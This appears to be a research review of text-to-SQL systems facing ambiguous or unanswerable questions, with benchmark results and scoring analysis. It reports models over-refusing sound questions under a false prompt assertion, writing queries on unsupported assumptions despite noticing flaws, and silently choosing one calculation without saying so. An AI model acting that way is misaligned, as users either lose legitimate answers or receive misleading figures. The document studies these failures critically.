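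Suppose the manager asks for "revenue last quarter" and *c* = 4, with a 60% chance that the manager means all orders and a 40% chance that the manager means only completed ones. Suppose also that the system writes a correct query 95% of the time once it knows the meaning. The question is certainly answerable, so *u* = 0.

| Action | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Answer at once, counting all orders | 0.57 − 4 × 0.43 = −1.15 |
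| Abstain | 0 |
| Ask, then answer | 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 − *k* = 0.75 − *k* |

Asking is best as long as *k* is below 0.75. If 97% of the company's managers meant all orders, answering at once would score about 0.61, and asking would be worthwhile only if *k* were below 0.14. A clarifying question about "profit margin by region" would waste the manager's time, because the database has no cost column and the system would have to refuse whatever the manager replied.

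*CATWAY* (2026), a paper on robots that follow instructions, gives the same condition: asking is worthwhile when the answer lowers the expected cost of the decision by more than the cost of the question. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models people's clarifying questions in terms of expected regret, the loss someone risks by acting now instead of with full information. The cost *k* is hard to measure. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question can also affect politeness and the relationship with the user, and a third question in a row presumably annoys people more than the first.

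A few benchmarks now score conversations. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) presents one in which each ambiguous question appears twice, each time with a simulated user who means something different. A system that picks one meaning without asking therefore satisfies at most one of these users, unless it hedges by returning the columns for both meanings. The system may ask up to three clarifying questions before it must either write a query or explain why it can't. *ABISS* reports execution accuracy on answerable and ambiguous questions separately from the share of unanswerable questions that received an acceptable explanation.

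Ten models were tested, and in one setting they were told what kind of flaw each question had. On ambiguous questions about BIRD's databases, average accuracy was 20.3% when the models had to respond immediately, 64.6% when they could ask for clarification, and 72.4% when they received the intended meaning in advance. Most of the remaining loss came from conversations in which a model didn't ask.

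Neither score penalizes clarifying questions, so a system could ask one about every clear request without losing points. At *c* = 4, an answer needs an 80% chance of being correct, and even the 72.4% accuracy is below that. The true accuracy may be higher, since experts judged only 83.1% of sampled reference queries correct.

### Precision, recall and coverage when few questions are unanswerable

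Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, and that the detector has the same error rates as in the earlier example, catching 90% of them and wrongly stopping 10% of the rest:

| Question | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Answerable | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The system makes 45 correct refusals and, if it could have answered the other 95 questions correctly, 95 false ones. The usual measures give very different impressions of this detector:

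- Precision, the share of refusals that are correct, is 45/140, or 32%.
- Recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the detector catches, is 45/50, or 90%.
- F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 47%.
- Coverage, the share of all questions that the system answers, is 860/1,000, or 86%.

The detector sorts 90% of the questions correctly, which sounds good until one notices that never refusing would sort 95% correctly.

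The detector can be useful even with a precision of 32%. If the system writes a correct query for every answerable question it attempts, it scores 950 − 50*c* points without the detector and 45 + 855 − 5*c*, or 900 − 5*c*, with it. The detector lowers the total from 950 to 900 at *c* = 0 but raises it from 750 to 880 at *c* = 4. The two totals are equal at a penalty of about 1.1, so the detector is worth having if users would rather lose two correct answers than receive one wrong number.

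Coverage means little without the accuracy of the answers given, because a system can raise that accuracy by refusing all but the easiest questions. With GPT-4o and a penalty of 1, Song and colleagues' safeguards raised accuracy from 54% to 69% but lowered coverage from 84% to 55%. The penalty score rose from 0.08 to 0.24. At a penalty of 9, GPT-4o scored −3.02 without the safeguards. With them, the system refused almost every question and scored 0.03, the same as if it had refused them all.

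Refusing every question scores only 3% here because only 3% of the questions were unanswerable. It scores 50% on TrustSQL, where half of the questions are unanswerable, so comparing raw penalty scores between benchmarks is misleading. When Song and colleagues reweighted their results as if 20% or 33% of the questions were unanswerable, the system still beat refusing everything at a penalty of 1, by 0.16 and 0.12 respectively.

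### Early results with the penalty score

Lee, Chay and colleagues built their benchmark from Spider and three datasets about flights, university courses and hospital records. They wrote questions about columns the databases had never contained, rather than deleting existing columns. Some of these imaginary columns resembled real ones, some would have fitted into the database, and others came from unrelated subjects. The benchmark also includes requests that SQL can't handle and questions that need outside knowledge. All the new unanswerable questions went into the test set, so no system could train on them.

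The models are now outdated, but the results show how much the penalty matters. A system in which GPT-4o screened the questions and GPT-3.5 wrote the SQL scored 88.9 on the flight questions at *c* = 0 and −2.5 at *c* = 10. The drop is ten times the error rate, so about 9% of the system's responses were wrong. Refusing every question would have scored 50 at any penalty.

When GPT-4o also checked the finished queries, the score at *c* = 10 rose to 51.4, but the score at *c* = 0 fell to 54.5. Across all four datasets, only one other result at *c* = 10 was above 50. It was 50.1, from a system that answered one Spider question correctly and abstained on the rest.

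Both checks still missed some errors. One question asked for the average attendance capacity of an orchestra's shows. The database recorded attendance but not capacity, and the system returned the average attendance, 1326.4.

The 2024 competition described in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) used the same score with *c* = 10. Its test had 1,167 questions about hospital records, one fifth of them unanswerable. The winner among the eight teams that finished had fine-tuned ChatGPT, and scored 88.17 at *c* = 0 and 81.32 at *c* = 10. Eight errors account for that difference, and at *c* = *N* they reduced the score to −711.83. The last-place team scored −713.37 at *c* = 10, while refusing every question would have scored 20. The organizers caution that one effective technique, fine-tuning a model on its own labels for the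 test questions, may not carry over to live use.

### Who should set the penalty

The choice of *c* can change which system scores higher. In the 2024 competition, the AIRI NLP team made 29 errors and Saama Technologies made 20, but AIRI NLP also had more correct responses. At *c* = 10, AIRI NLP led by 44.04 to 36.08. If *c* had been above about 20, Saama Technologies would have led.

Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each test question and setting the penalty for errors at *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. One model can then do well at every threshold by adjusting its caution.

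This makes a test fair, but a company still has to choose a threshold for its own database. The people who bear the consequences of a wrong figure are better placed to choose it than the vendor, who may prefer a tool that rarely refuses. A finance department can ask how many correct answers it would give up to avoid a wrong one, and it can set different penalties for errors in a published report and in a quick internal check.

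A single penalty also treats all errors as equally harmful, a limitation that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that using the wrong definition of revenue costs 1 point, while presenting revenue shares as profit margins costs 20. Consider two queries, each with a 90% chance of being correct:

| Chance of a wrong definition | Chance that the data do not exist | Expected score for answering |
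|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 0.90 − 0.08 − 0.40 = 0.42 |
| 2% | 8% | 0.90 − 0.02 − 1.60 = −0.72 |

The system should answer in the first case and refuse in the second. With a single penalty of 4, it would answer in both. The penalty score is also the same whether the system makes a choice silently or says "including pending orders" in its reply, although the manager can correct a stated choice much more easily.

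Companies often don't know enough about the costs of different errors to set separate penalties. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) instead proposes limiting how often a classifier may reject inputs from each class. A company could likewise cap the rate of false refusals and, among the systems that stay under it, choose the one with the fewest wrong answers.

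Benchmark makers can avoid choosing a penalty by publishing the counts behind the score. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) separately reports correct answers, refusals, and queries that ran but were wrong. If a benchmark also separates correct refusals from false ones, readers can calculate the score for any penalty.

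## How current models respond to flawed questions

The benchmark *PremiseSQL*, which Lin, Li and colleagues released in October 2026, scores correct and false refusals separately. It pairs 1,800 flawed questions with the 1,800 Spider and BIRD questions they are based on, so a system that refuses everything does well on the flawed questions but fails on the originals.

### Building and scoring the pairs

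Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rewrite original questions to add exactly one flaw to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was told to reject any doubtful case, reviewed the results, and people then reviewed the questions it passed. Of 15,192 candidates, 6,408 passed the first review and 2,248 passed the second. Ambiguity was hard to produce on purpose, and only 200 of 4,280 attempts passed. The final set has 200 questions for each of nine types of flaw.

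Questions of one type, missing schema, keep their original wording, but part of the schema needed to answer them is hidden. These questions did not go through either review, so some may still be answerable from the remaining columns.

Sixteen models answered all 3,600 questions under three prompts:

- The plain prompt gives the schema and the question and tells the model to generate SQL. The reply format allows an empty query, but nothing in the instructions suggests one.
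- The mild warning adds that the question "may contain errors" and that the model must assess its validity before answering.
- The flat assertion states that the question is logically flawed and tells the model to explain the problem.

With the mild warning and the flat assertion, the model must also declare whether the question is valid.

The benchmark scores replies to flawed questions in three ways. Detection is the share of replies that recognize a flaw, and type identification is the share that explain the right one. The abstention score is 1 if the model withholds the query, 0.5 if it partly withholds it, and 0 if it writes the query in full. For the original questions, the benchmark records how often the model writes a query and how often it says the question is valid.

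Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 independently judge the replies to flawed questions, then averaged their verdicts. On a sample of 2,160 replies, the judges' agreement with two human annotators ranged from 0.82 to 0.97, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Both judges were also among the models tested, but leaving out their verdicts on their own replies changed the average scores by less than 0.001.

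### What a warning gains and costs

The averages over the 16 models show a clear trade-off:

| Score | Plain prompt | Mild warning | Flat assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed: detection | 0.319 | 0.672 | 0.931 |
| Flawed: type identification | 0.311 | 0.619 | 0.790 |
| Flawed: abstention | 0.177 | 0.635 | 0.936 |
| Original: query written | 0.988 | 0.903 | 0.523 |
| Original: declared valid | not recorded | 0.826 | 0.321 |

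With the plain prompt, models detected fewer than a third of the flaws, and they often wrote a query even when they detected one. One flawed question was "What are all the titles?", for a database in which both songs and albums have titles. Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out the ambiguity and then returned a combined list of both, which the question had not requested.

The mild warning doubled detection but reduced the number of queries written by about 9 per 100 original questions. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many questions are flawed. If 100 of every 1,000 questions are flawed, and the abstention score is treated as a refusal rate, the average model given the mild warning would correctly withhold about 64 queries and wrongly withhold about 87. With the flat assertion, it would correctly withhold 94 and wrongly withhold 429.

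The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Detection: plain | Detection: mild | Detection: flat | Originals: plain | Originals: mild | Originals: flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.492 | 0.673 | 0.853 | 0.984 | 0.969 | 0.788 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.417 | 0.717 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.352 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.272 | 0.706 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.941 |
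| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.422 | 0.898 | 0.978 | 0.938 | 0.455 | 0.149 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.315 | 0.723 | 0.968 | 0.992 | 0.737 | 0.004 |

The columns headed "Originals" give the share of original questions for which the model wrote a query. Claude Opus 5.5 detected the most flaws without a warning, though it still missed half of them. It improved on Claude Opus 4.6, which detected only 0.281 of the flaws with the plain prompt, and GPT-6.1 Sol improved on GPT-5.4, which detected 0.261. But newer models were not always better. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash detected 0.247 of the flaws, while the older V3.2 detected 0.422.

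Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made the best use of the mild warning. In the example of 1,000 questions, it would correctly withhold about 71 queries and wrongly withhold only 5. DeepSeek V3.2 detected more flaws, but it would wrongly withhold about 490. Qwen3.5-397B accepted the flat assertion and refused almost every original question, so its detection score of 0.968 under that prompt is weak evidence that it can tell flawed questions from sound ones.

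With the flat assertion, models' "invalid" verdicts were little more accurate than random guesses. Half of the questions were flawed, and only 59% of those that models called invalid were actually flawed, compared with 80% under the mild warning.

Lin and colleagues also ran the queries that models wrote for 1,726 original questions. About 72% returned the reference result under both the plain prompt and the mild warning, and 76% did under the flat assertion. The flat assertion therefore led to fewer right answers mainly because models wrote fewer queries, not because the queries were worse. The rise to 76% was small, which suggests that models also refused questions they would have got right.

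### Why a clash is easier to notice than a gap

With the mild warning, detection ranged from 0.193 to 0.972 depending on the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Example | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the question | A film released both in 1945 and after 2000 | 0.972 |
| Contradiction with the schema | An actor's email address, when no table stores one | 0.923 |
| Beyond SQL | "How many tweets are likely to be posted next Wednesday?" | 0.900 |
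| Outside knowledge | Films nominated for an Oscar, when no table records nominations | 0.861 |
| Undefined concept | A user's yearly number of "impactful reviews" | 0.757 |
| Missing condition | Coins that rose in price "in that day", with no day given | 0.611 |
| Missing schema | "List the powers of Hunter Zolomon", with the needed tables hidden | 0.586 |
| Ambiguity | "Which product had the highest sales in 2018?" | 0.242 |
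| Unclear intent | "What is the situation with their followers?" | 0.193 |

Both halves of the film contradiction are in the sentence, so the model only has to compare them. The request for "highest sales" looks fine, but "sales" could mean the number of orders, the quantity sold, or revenue before or after discounts, and each reading gives a valid query. To detect the ambiguity, the model has to generate a second reading, even though the first is enough to finish the task.

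Research outside databases supports this explanation. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models struggled to name passages that had been deleted from a document, even when given both the original and the shortened version. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), on AI checks of clinical notes, relates this to the attention mechanism, which a language model uses to look up relevant parts of its input, because a gap provides nothing to look up. In AbsenceBench, marking each gap with a placeholder recovered much of the lost performance. When a manager asks for revenue without saying which kind, no placeholder marks the omission, and the model has no complete version of the question for comparison.

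Models can find some gaps by looking at the schema. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks that lack essential information, which they can request from a simulated colleague. Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the problems in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it saw only the task description. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the task description. Many gaps therefore can't be found without looking at the schema, but the models in PremiseSQL had the schema and still missed most ambiguities.

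### How a flawed question becomes a query

Lin and colleagues examined 8,000 replies that had failed to identify the flaw in the question, 500 from each model. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 labeled each reply for four failure mechanisms, and a label counted only if both assigned it. A reply could have several labels.

| Mechanism | What the model does | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported assumption | Supplies a meaning, value or substitute that neither the question nor the schema supports | 72.6% |
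| Misused context | Treats a few example rows as the whole table, or denies that an available column exists | 10.8% |
| Reinterpreted contradiction | Changes the conditions so that they no longer clash, for example by turning "and" into "or" | 1.4% |
| Dropped condition | Ignores a clearly stated requirement | 0.9% |

The judges did not agree on a label for the remaining 16.3%. The sample excludes missing-schema questions because the researchers could not recover exactly which parts of the schema each model had seen.

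When asked "How many serious allergies does Mrs. Saundra Monahan have?", Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the question as answerable, although the table holds a code and a description for each allergy but nothing about severity. Its query counted the descriptions that contained "serious" or "severe", which assumes that the description of a serious allergy includes one of those words. A description that only named peanuts would not match, so the query could return 0 for a patient with a dangerous allergy.

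GPT-5.4 identified the missing severity field but counted all of the patient's allergies as the closest interpretation. ChatGLM-5.1 declined to write a query. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6's reply is the kind of failure that the 72.6% refers to, because the sample excludes replies that correctly identified the flaw and answered anyway.

Those replies can be just as misleading if the user sees only the number. When asked how many tweets were likely next Wednesday, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash explained that past data could not determine the forecast. It still counted past Wednesday tweets and labeled the result `likely_tweets`, much as the invented company's sales query labeled revenue shares `profit_margin`.

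Warnings change the kind of failure as well as the number. Unsupported assumptions fell from 81% of the sampled failures with the plain prompt to 31% with the flat assertion, while misused context rose from 1.5% to 58%. Most replies to flawed questions under the flat assertion were refusals, so many of the remaining failures were refusals for the wrong reason.

The same mistake can lead a model to reject a good question. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to write a query for one original question, about when Roma had hosted the Olympic Games, because Roma was not in the sample rows. The full table might well have contained it.

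### Why models answer anyway

Telling a model to write SQL that answers a question presupposes that the question has an answer. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested the effect of such presuppositions by turning about 13,000 claims into requests that ranged from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence. The more strongly a request presupposed that a claim was true, the more often models agreed with it. Even with reasoning switched on, models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims when the request was a demand.

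A model may therefore be able to recognize flawed questions but not do so under the usual instructions. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested a neutral instruction on the small open model Qwen3-4B, telling it to answer if the given information was sufficient and otherwise abstain. On history, mathematics and science questions, the score on unanswerable items rose from 47.0% to 74.8%, while the score on answerable ones barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.3%. PremiseSQL's mild warning mentions only errors, which may be one reason it led to a larger loss of good answers. However, the two tests use different tasks and models, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

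Training also matters. BullshitBench, whose results Arena publishes, contains 100 nonsensical questions in the vocabulary of fields such as finance and medicine. Across 88 model configurations, the rate of clear objection ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate and GPT-5.4 reached 48%, a gap that model size alone does not explain. Yet the two models scored almost the same on PremiseSQL with the plain prompt, at 0.263 and 0.261, so a model that challenges nonsense in conversation will not necessarily challenge a flawed request for SQL.

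The evidence is mixed on whether training models to be helpful makes them abstain from answering less often. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of one open model from successive stages of its training. Learning from example replies and from people's preferences increased abstention on most types of unanswerable question, but reduced it when the context lacked essential details, perhaps because the training examples included few such cases. A final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention overall.

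Penalizing wrong answers during training can teach a model a general policy of answering or refusing, rather than good judgment about when to abstain. In an experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model earned 1 point for a correct answer to a math problem, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for an error. It initially got 70.1% of its answers right, so answering and abstaining would earn the same average score at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. After training with a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of problems. With four times the penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that it had previously solved in all eight attempts. Qwen3.5-397B followed a similar general policy under the flat assertion.

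### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can be less likely than other models to decline unanswerable questions. In a 2025 study, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Two open reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Letting them reason at greater length improved their accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The models often included expressions of doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

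Later work confirms this for small and medium-sized open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the versions without reasoning training were generally better at abstaining. The reasoning models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but then carried on. Rewarding models for stopping at that point raised abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. Li and Gu likewise found that when Qwen3-4B identified a missing premise, it answered anyway more than 40% of the time.

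Reasoning does not cause the damage that Kirichenko and colleagues measured in every model or with every kind of flaw. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy by 2% to 11% on their requests, although models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which includes tasks with incorrect physics, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. The damage therefore seems to come from how developers trained certain models, rather than being a necessary effect of reasoning. PremiseSQL used each model's default settings, so it cannot show whether more reasoning would help with databases.

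### How far the results apply to a company's database

The flat assertion is false for every original question, and no sensible company would put it in a product. It also leaves out the instruction to generate SQL, so the fall to 0.523 partly reflects deference to a false statement and partly a natural response to being asked only for an explanation. The result shows how easily a prompt can sway a model's verdict, but the score under an honest warning would be closer to the 0.903 under the mild one.

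The constructed flaws may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may not capture the mistakes users naturally make. The strict reviews kept the clearest cases, which probably helped the models. Detection also seems to depend heavily on how the flaw was constructed. Models detected the flaw 92% of the time when a rewritten question asked for a column the database never had, but only 59% of the time when the question was unchanged and its tables had been partly hidden. Data is missing in both cases, but in the second, the remaining columns may offer a plausible substitute or even a legitimate route to the answer. Some of the original questions may also be ambiguous.

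Another limit is that nobody can reply to the model. Claude Opus 5.5 received no credit for abstaining when it listed song and album titles together, although a user who read the explanation could have picked the set they wanted.

The conversations tested by Sullutrone and colleagues showed that letting the user reply helps only if the model asks. Trinh and colleagues tested four leading models on 150 database tasks. The models solved 86% to 91% within three attempts when they had all the information, but 5% to 39% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. The tasks are deliberately hard because the model must resolve all three to five gaps in each one.

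The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely asked for clarification and proceeded confidently on wrong assumptions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more often but too broadly. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

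## Calculation choices that models make without saying so

Most of the ambiguous questions in the benchmarks so far are unclear about what a word refers to, such as which column holds "sales". A question can also be ambiguous when every word matches a column, if it doesn't specify how to calculate the figure. Xu and colleagues give the example of the "average rental price per day" in a film rental database. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Their daily prices are $3 and $1, which average $2.00. But dividing the average price of $6 by the average rental period of four days gives $1.50.

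```sql
AVG(price / days)         -- 2.00
AVG(price) / AVG(days)    -- 1.50
```

The first formula gives every film equal weight and suits someone who wants to know what a typical film costs per day, while the second gives more weight to films with long rental periods and suits someone who wants to know what a day of rental brings in. In the film database that comes with Spider, the choice changes the figure for every film rating and can change their order. Of three ratings that Xu and colleagues show, G is the most expensive by the first formula (0.668, against 0.662 for R and 0.642 for PG) and the cheapest by the second (0.597, against 0.616 for R and 0.600 for PG).

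### Four common choices

The four sample rows of the invented company's `orders` table are enough to produce four choices of this kind:

| Choice | Question | One interpretation | Another interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows or distinct entities | How many customers have we served? | 4, counting every order | 3, counting each customer once |
| Ties | Which region has the fewest orders? | West or South, whichever comes first | West and South |
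| Missing values | What is the average order worth? | $1,867, over the three orders with a price | $1,400, over all four orders |
| Average of averages | What does the average customer spend per order? | $1,867, if each order counts once | $1,625, if each customer counts once |

SQL has a short, natural way to write each of these, and whoever uses it makes a choice, perhaps without noticing. `LIMIT 1` returns a single region even if two are tied. `AVG(amount)` skips the order without a price, while `SUM(amount) / COUNT(*)` includes it in the count. Xu and colleagues call it a silent choice when the system picks an interpretation without telling the user.

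### The study of public debt and growth

A choice of this kind contributed to a well-known error in economics. In 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year between 1946 and 2009. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited their work to support austerity. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, recalculated the figure from the original spreadsheet and found average growth of 2.2% a year.

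Reinhart and Rogoff averaged growth within each country and then averaged those results across countries. New Zealand had only one year in their high-debt group, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That year counted as much as the United Kingdom's 19 years, in which growth averaged 2.4%.

Xu and colleagues use the study to illustrate the averaging choice, but that choice explains only part of the error. Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out some postwar years, and a spreadsheet mistake had dropped five countries. Herndon and colleagues calculated the effects separately and together:

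| Data | Each year counts once | Each country counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| With the missing years and countries | 1.7% | 0.0% |

A copying error accounts for the last 0.1 points. The averaging choice moves the result by 0.3 points on the complete data and by 1.7 points on the incomplete data. The main reason for the difference is New Zealand, which grew strongly in three of the four high-debt years that Reinhart and Rogoff left out. The effect of a calculation choice therefore depends on the data, and nobody can predict it from the wording of the question.

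Counting each country once has some merit. Herndon and colleagues concede that consecutive years in one country may resemble each other, so 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one year in New Zealand. They object that Reinhart and Rogoff never justified this choice. AI systems that do whole analyses also differ in the choices they make. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents tested the same hypothesis on the same data, and separate runs often reached opposite conclusions through a series of defensible choices.

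### Three requests that differ in one phrase

If a model returns only the $2.00 figure, it may be unable to write the other query, or it may be able to write it but not offer it. Xu and colleagues built SpecBridge to tell these cases apart. Each test is a set of three requests that are identical except for one phrase. In the film example, the phrases are:

- "the average of each film's daily price", which permits only the first formula
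- "average price divided by average duration", which permits only the second
- "average rental price per day", which leaves the choice open

If a model gets a specific request wrong, it can't do that calculation. If it gets both specific requests right but answers the open request with only one of the two results, it has failed to report the choice between them. Raising the choice in reply to a specific request is a false alarm, because the wording of that request already determines which calculation to use.

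All three requests use the same prompt. It tells the model to state any important assumption that the request leaves unsettled and to add queries for other supported interpretations. The model can submit a main query and up to two alternatives, so it can give both results. A program runs the queries and compares their results with those of the two reference queries. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judges only whether the explanation names the choice.

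To find choices that people leave open, Xu and colleagues looked at failures on 631 questions from BIRD and Spider. For each question, they compared a model's answer to the original wording with its answer to an exact description of the reference query. A program wrote the description, spelling out every join, filter, tie rule and treatment of missing values. When a model succeeded only with the description, the failure came from the original wording. Many of these failures were about which columns to return, but some came from a choice the question left open. The resulting library has 110 choices, including 57 that the wording leaves open.

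A program then generated new queries on 12 databases from existing benchmarks, without altering the data. Claude Opus 5.5 applied one choice from the library to each query and wrote the three requests. Code checked that the two interpretations returned different results, and two models checked that each request allowed the right interpretations. Two of the researchers rejected 75 of the 307 sets that passed, before seeing any model's results. These included every set about date ranges, because "between" includes both end dates in SQL and in nearly all benchmark references. The researchers also dropped types of choice that are almost always made the same way in benchmark references, which left 204 sets.

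A model wrote the requests, so some are stilted, such as one for the number of records with "high peer correlation", with 0.149 as the cutoff. But that model's style probably doesn't explain the results. When GPT-6 Sol rewrote the open requests in 60 sets, no model's rate of returning both interpretations changed significantly.

### What the models left out

Xu and colleagues tested four models, which answered 80% to 98% of the specific requests correctly and almost never raised a choice that the wording had settled. They did much worse on the open requests, even when they could compute both interpretations:

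| Model | Open requests answered with both interpretations |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

Models could usually compute the interpretations they left out. When the researchers asked for only the missing interpretation, the models computed it correctly 72% to 94% of the time, depending on the model, so better SQL writing would recover few of these omissions. Drawing several answers from the same model, a common way to look for disagreement, did not help either. Across 55 of the sets, five separate queries included both interpretations for at most 14 sets, while a single reply from Claude Sonnet 5.5 that included an explanation did so for 34.

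Xu and colleagues call this a failure to report, but the test can't always distinguish a model that identified the second interpretation and left it out from one that never identified it. Even when a reply named the choice and the model could compute both results, the reply gave only one result 10% to 65% of the time. For other kinds of ambiguity, failure to report explains only some of the missed interpretations. On questions from AMBROSIA, where the wording is ambiguous, the models could compute only 49% to 66% of the interpretations they missed.

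Models were least likely to report their choices about ties. Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both interpretations for 68% of the averaging choices and 43% of the counting choices, but for only one of 22 ties, and no other model did better on ties. One request was for the ten films with the most copies in stock, but 72 films had at least as many copies as the tenth. A model can state its tie rule without seeing the data, but it has to check the data to determine whether the rule affects the answer.

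Models don't always make the same silent choice. On SpecBridge's questions about ties and counting, they usually returned a single tied row and counted rows instead of entities. On BIRD's own questions on these topics, they more often returned all tied rows and counted entities.

### BIRD's unstated conventions

A benchmark with one reference query per question has to settle every choice the question leaves open. Xu and colleagues examined how reference queries do this when the wording gives no clue. For questions about an extreme value, such as the largest city, over 90% of the reference queries written by BIRD's and Spider's own annotators return one row. Only 21 of 247 do so in the older collections of geography and restaurant questions that Spider also includes. The same query can therefore be right in one part of Spider and wrong in another. *Establishing Best Practices for Building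 Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same problem in a BIRD question about the country with the smallest population, for which one valid query returns every tied country and another returns just one.

Xu and colleagues found 664 BIRD development questions that left a choice open and rewrote each reference query to follow the other interpretation. The answer changed for 156 of them, one in ten of all development questions. Some of the differences are very large:

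| Question (shortened) | BIRD's reference | Other interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the tallest superhero? | 1 hero | 2 tied heroes |
| How many banned cards have a white border? | 258 rows | 89 cards |
| How many patients with SJS have normal total protein? | 780 lab records | 37 patients |
| How many accounts in North Bohemia had a transaction with bank AB? | 2,260 rows | 55 accounts |

The researchers then gave the four models questions of this kind and confirmed by hand that both interpretations were valid for 79 of them. Measured against BIRD's references, 80 of the 316 answers were correct, or 25%. Another 99 matched the other interpretation, and accepting them raised accuracy to 57%. On 17 questions, all four models chose the interpretation that is wrong by BIRD's references.

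These 79 questions make up about 5% of the development set, so gaining 32 points on them would add only about 1.6 points to a system's overall score. That is still enough to change the order of closely matched systems.

Some of these references look like plain mistakes. Someone who asks how many patients have a normal result presumably wants the number of patients, 37, not the number of lab records. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, treat counting duplicates in such cases as an annotation error. Likewise, *SALUS* (2026), an audit of BIRD, classifies a query that returns only one of several tied accounts as incorrect SQL. Jin and Zhu found some kind of error in 52.8% of 498 BIRD questions. After they corrected a sample of 100 questions, one of 16 systems rose from seventh place to a tie for first.

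The distinction affects how to repair the benchmark. An incorrect reference only needs correcting, but an open question needs either two accepted answers or clearer wording. Zhu and Choi's experts made both kinds of repair, correcting 52% of the queries and 26% of the questions. Clearer wording makes scoring fairer but removes the kind of question that SpecBridge is meant to test.

### When "clear" questions are not clear

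Any test that uses BIRD questions as its examples of clear questions also contains these open choices. In *PremiseSQL*, 807 of the 1,800 original questions come from BIRD, and a model that calls one of them invalid because of an open choice is marked wrong. If one in ten of these questions has a choice that changes the answer, as in the development set, about 80 such objections would be reasonable. With the mild warning, the average model called about 310 of the 1,800 originals invalid, so open choices in the BIRD questions could explain some of the false alarms, but not most of them.

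The consequences may be worse in training, because a detector trained on BIRD questions labeled "clear" also learns to ignore open choices about ties and counting. A developer can reduce this risk by applying Xu and colleagues' edits to the reference queries and setting aside any question whose answer changes. This will miss some questions, because their automatic rules cover only some forms of each choice.

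### Decide-Then-Answer

Since models can usually compute the interpretations they leave out, a system can recover many of them without a better model. Xu and colleagues propose a method called Decide-Then-Answer:

1. The model lists the interpretations of the request and writes each one out as a complete request. If there is only one, the model answers it in a second call and the process ends.
2. If there are several, the model answers each in a separate call, up to a limit of four.
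3. The system runs the queries, drops any that fail and merges those with identical results.
4. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives.
5. If the user picks an alternative, the system keeps the original request word for word and adds a clause that states the choice.

For "revenue last quarter", the manager might see $4.8 million including pending orders and $4.2 million for completed orders only. If no orders were pending, the two figures would match and the manager would see only one. *Probing Ambiguity* also discards interpretations that give the same result. This keeps replies short, but it hides the choice from someone who saves the query for a monthly report, even though the results may differ in a later month.

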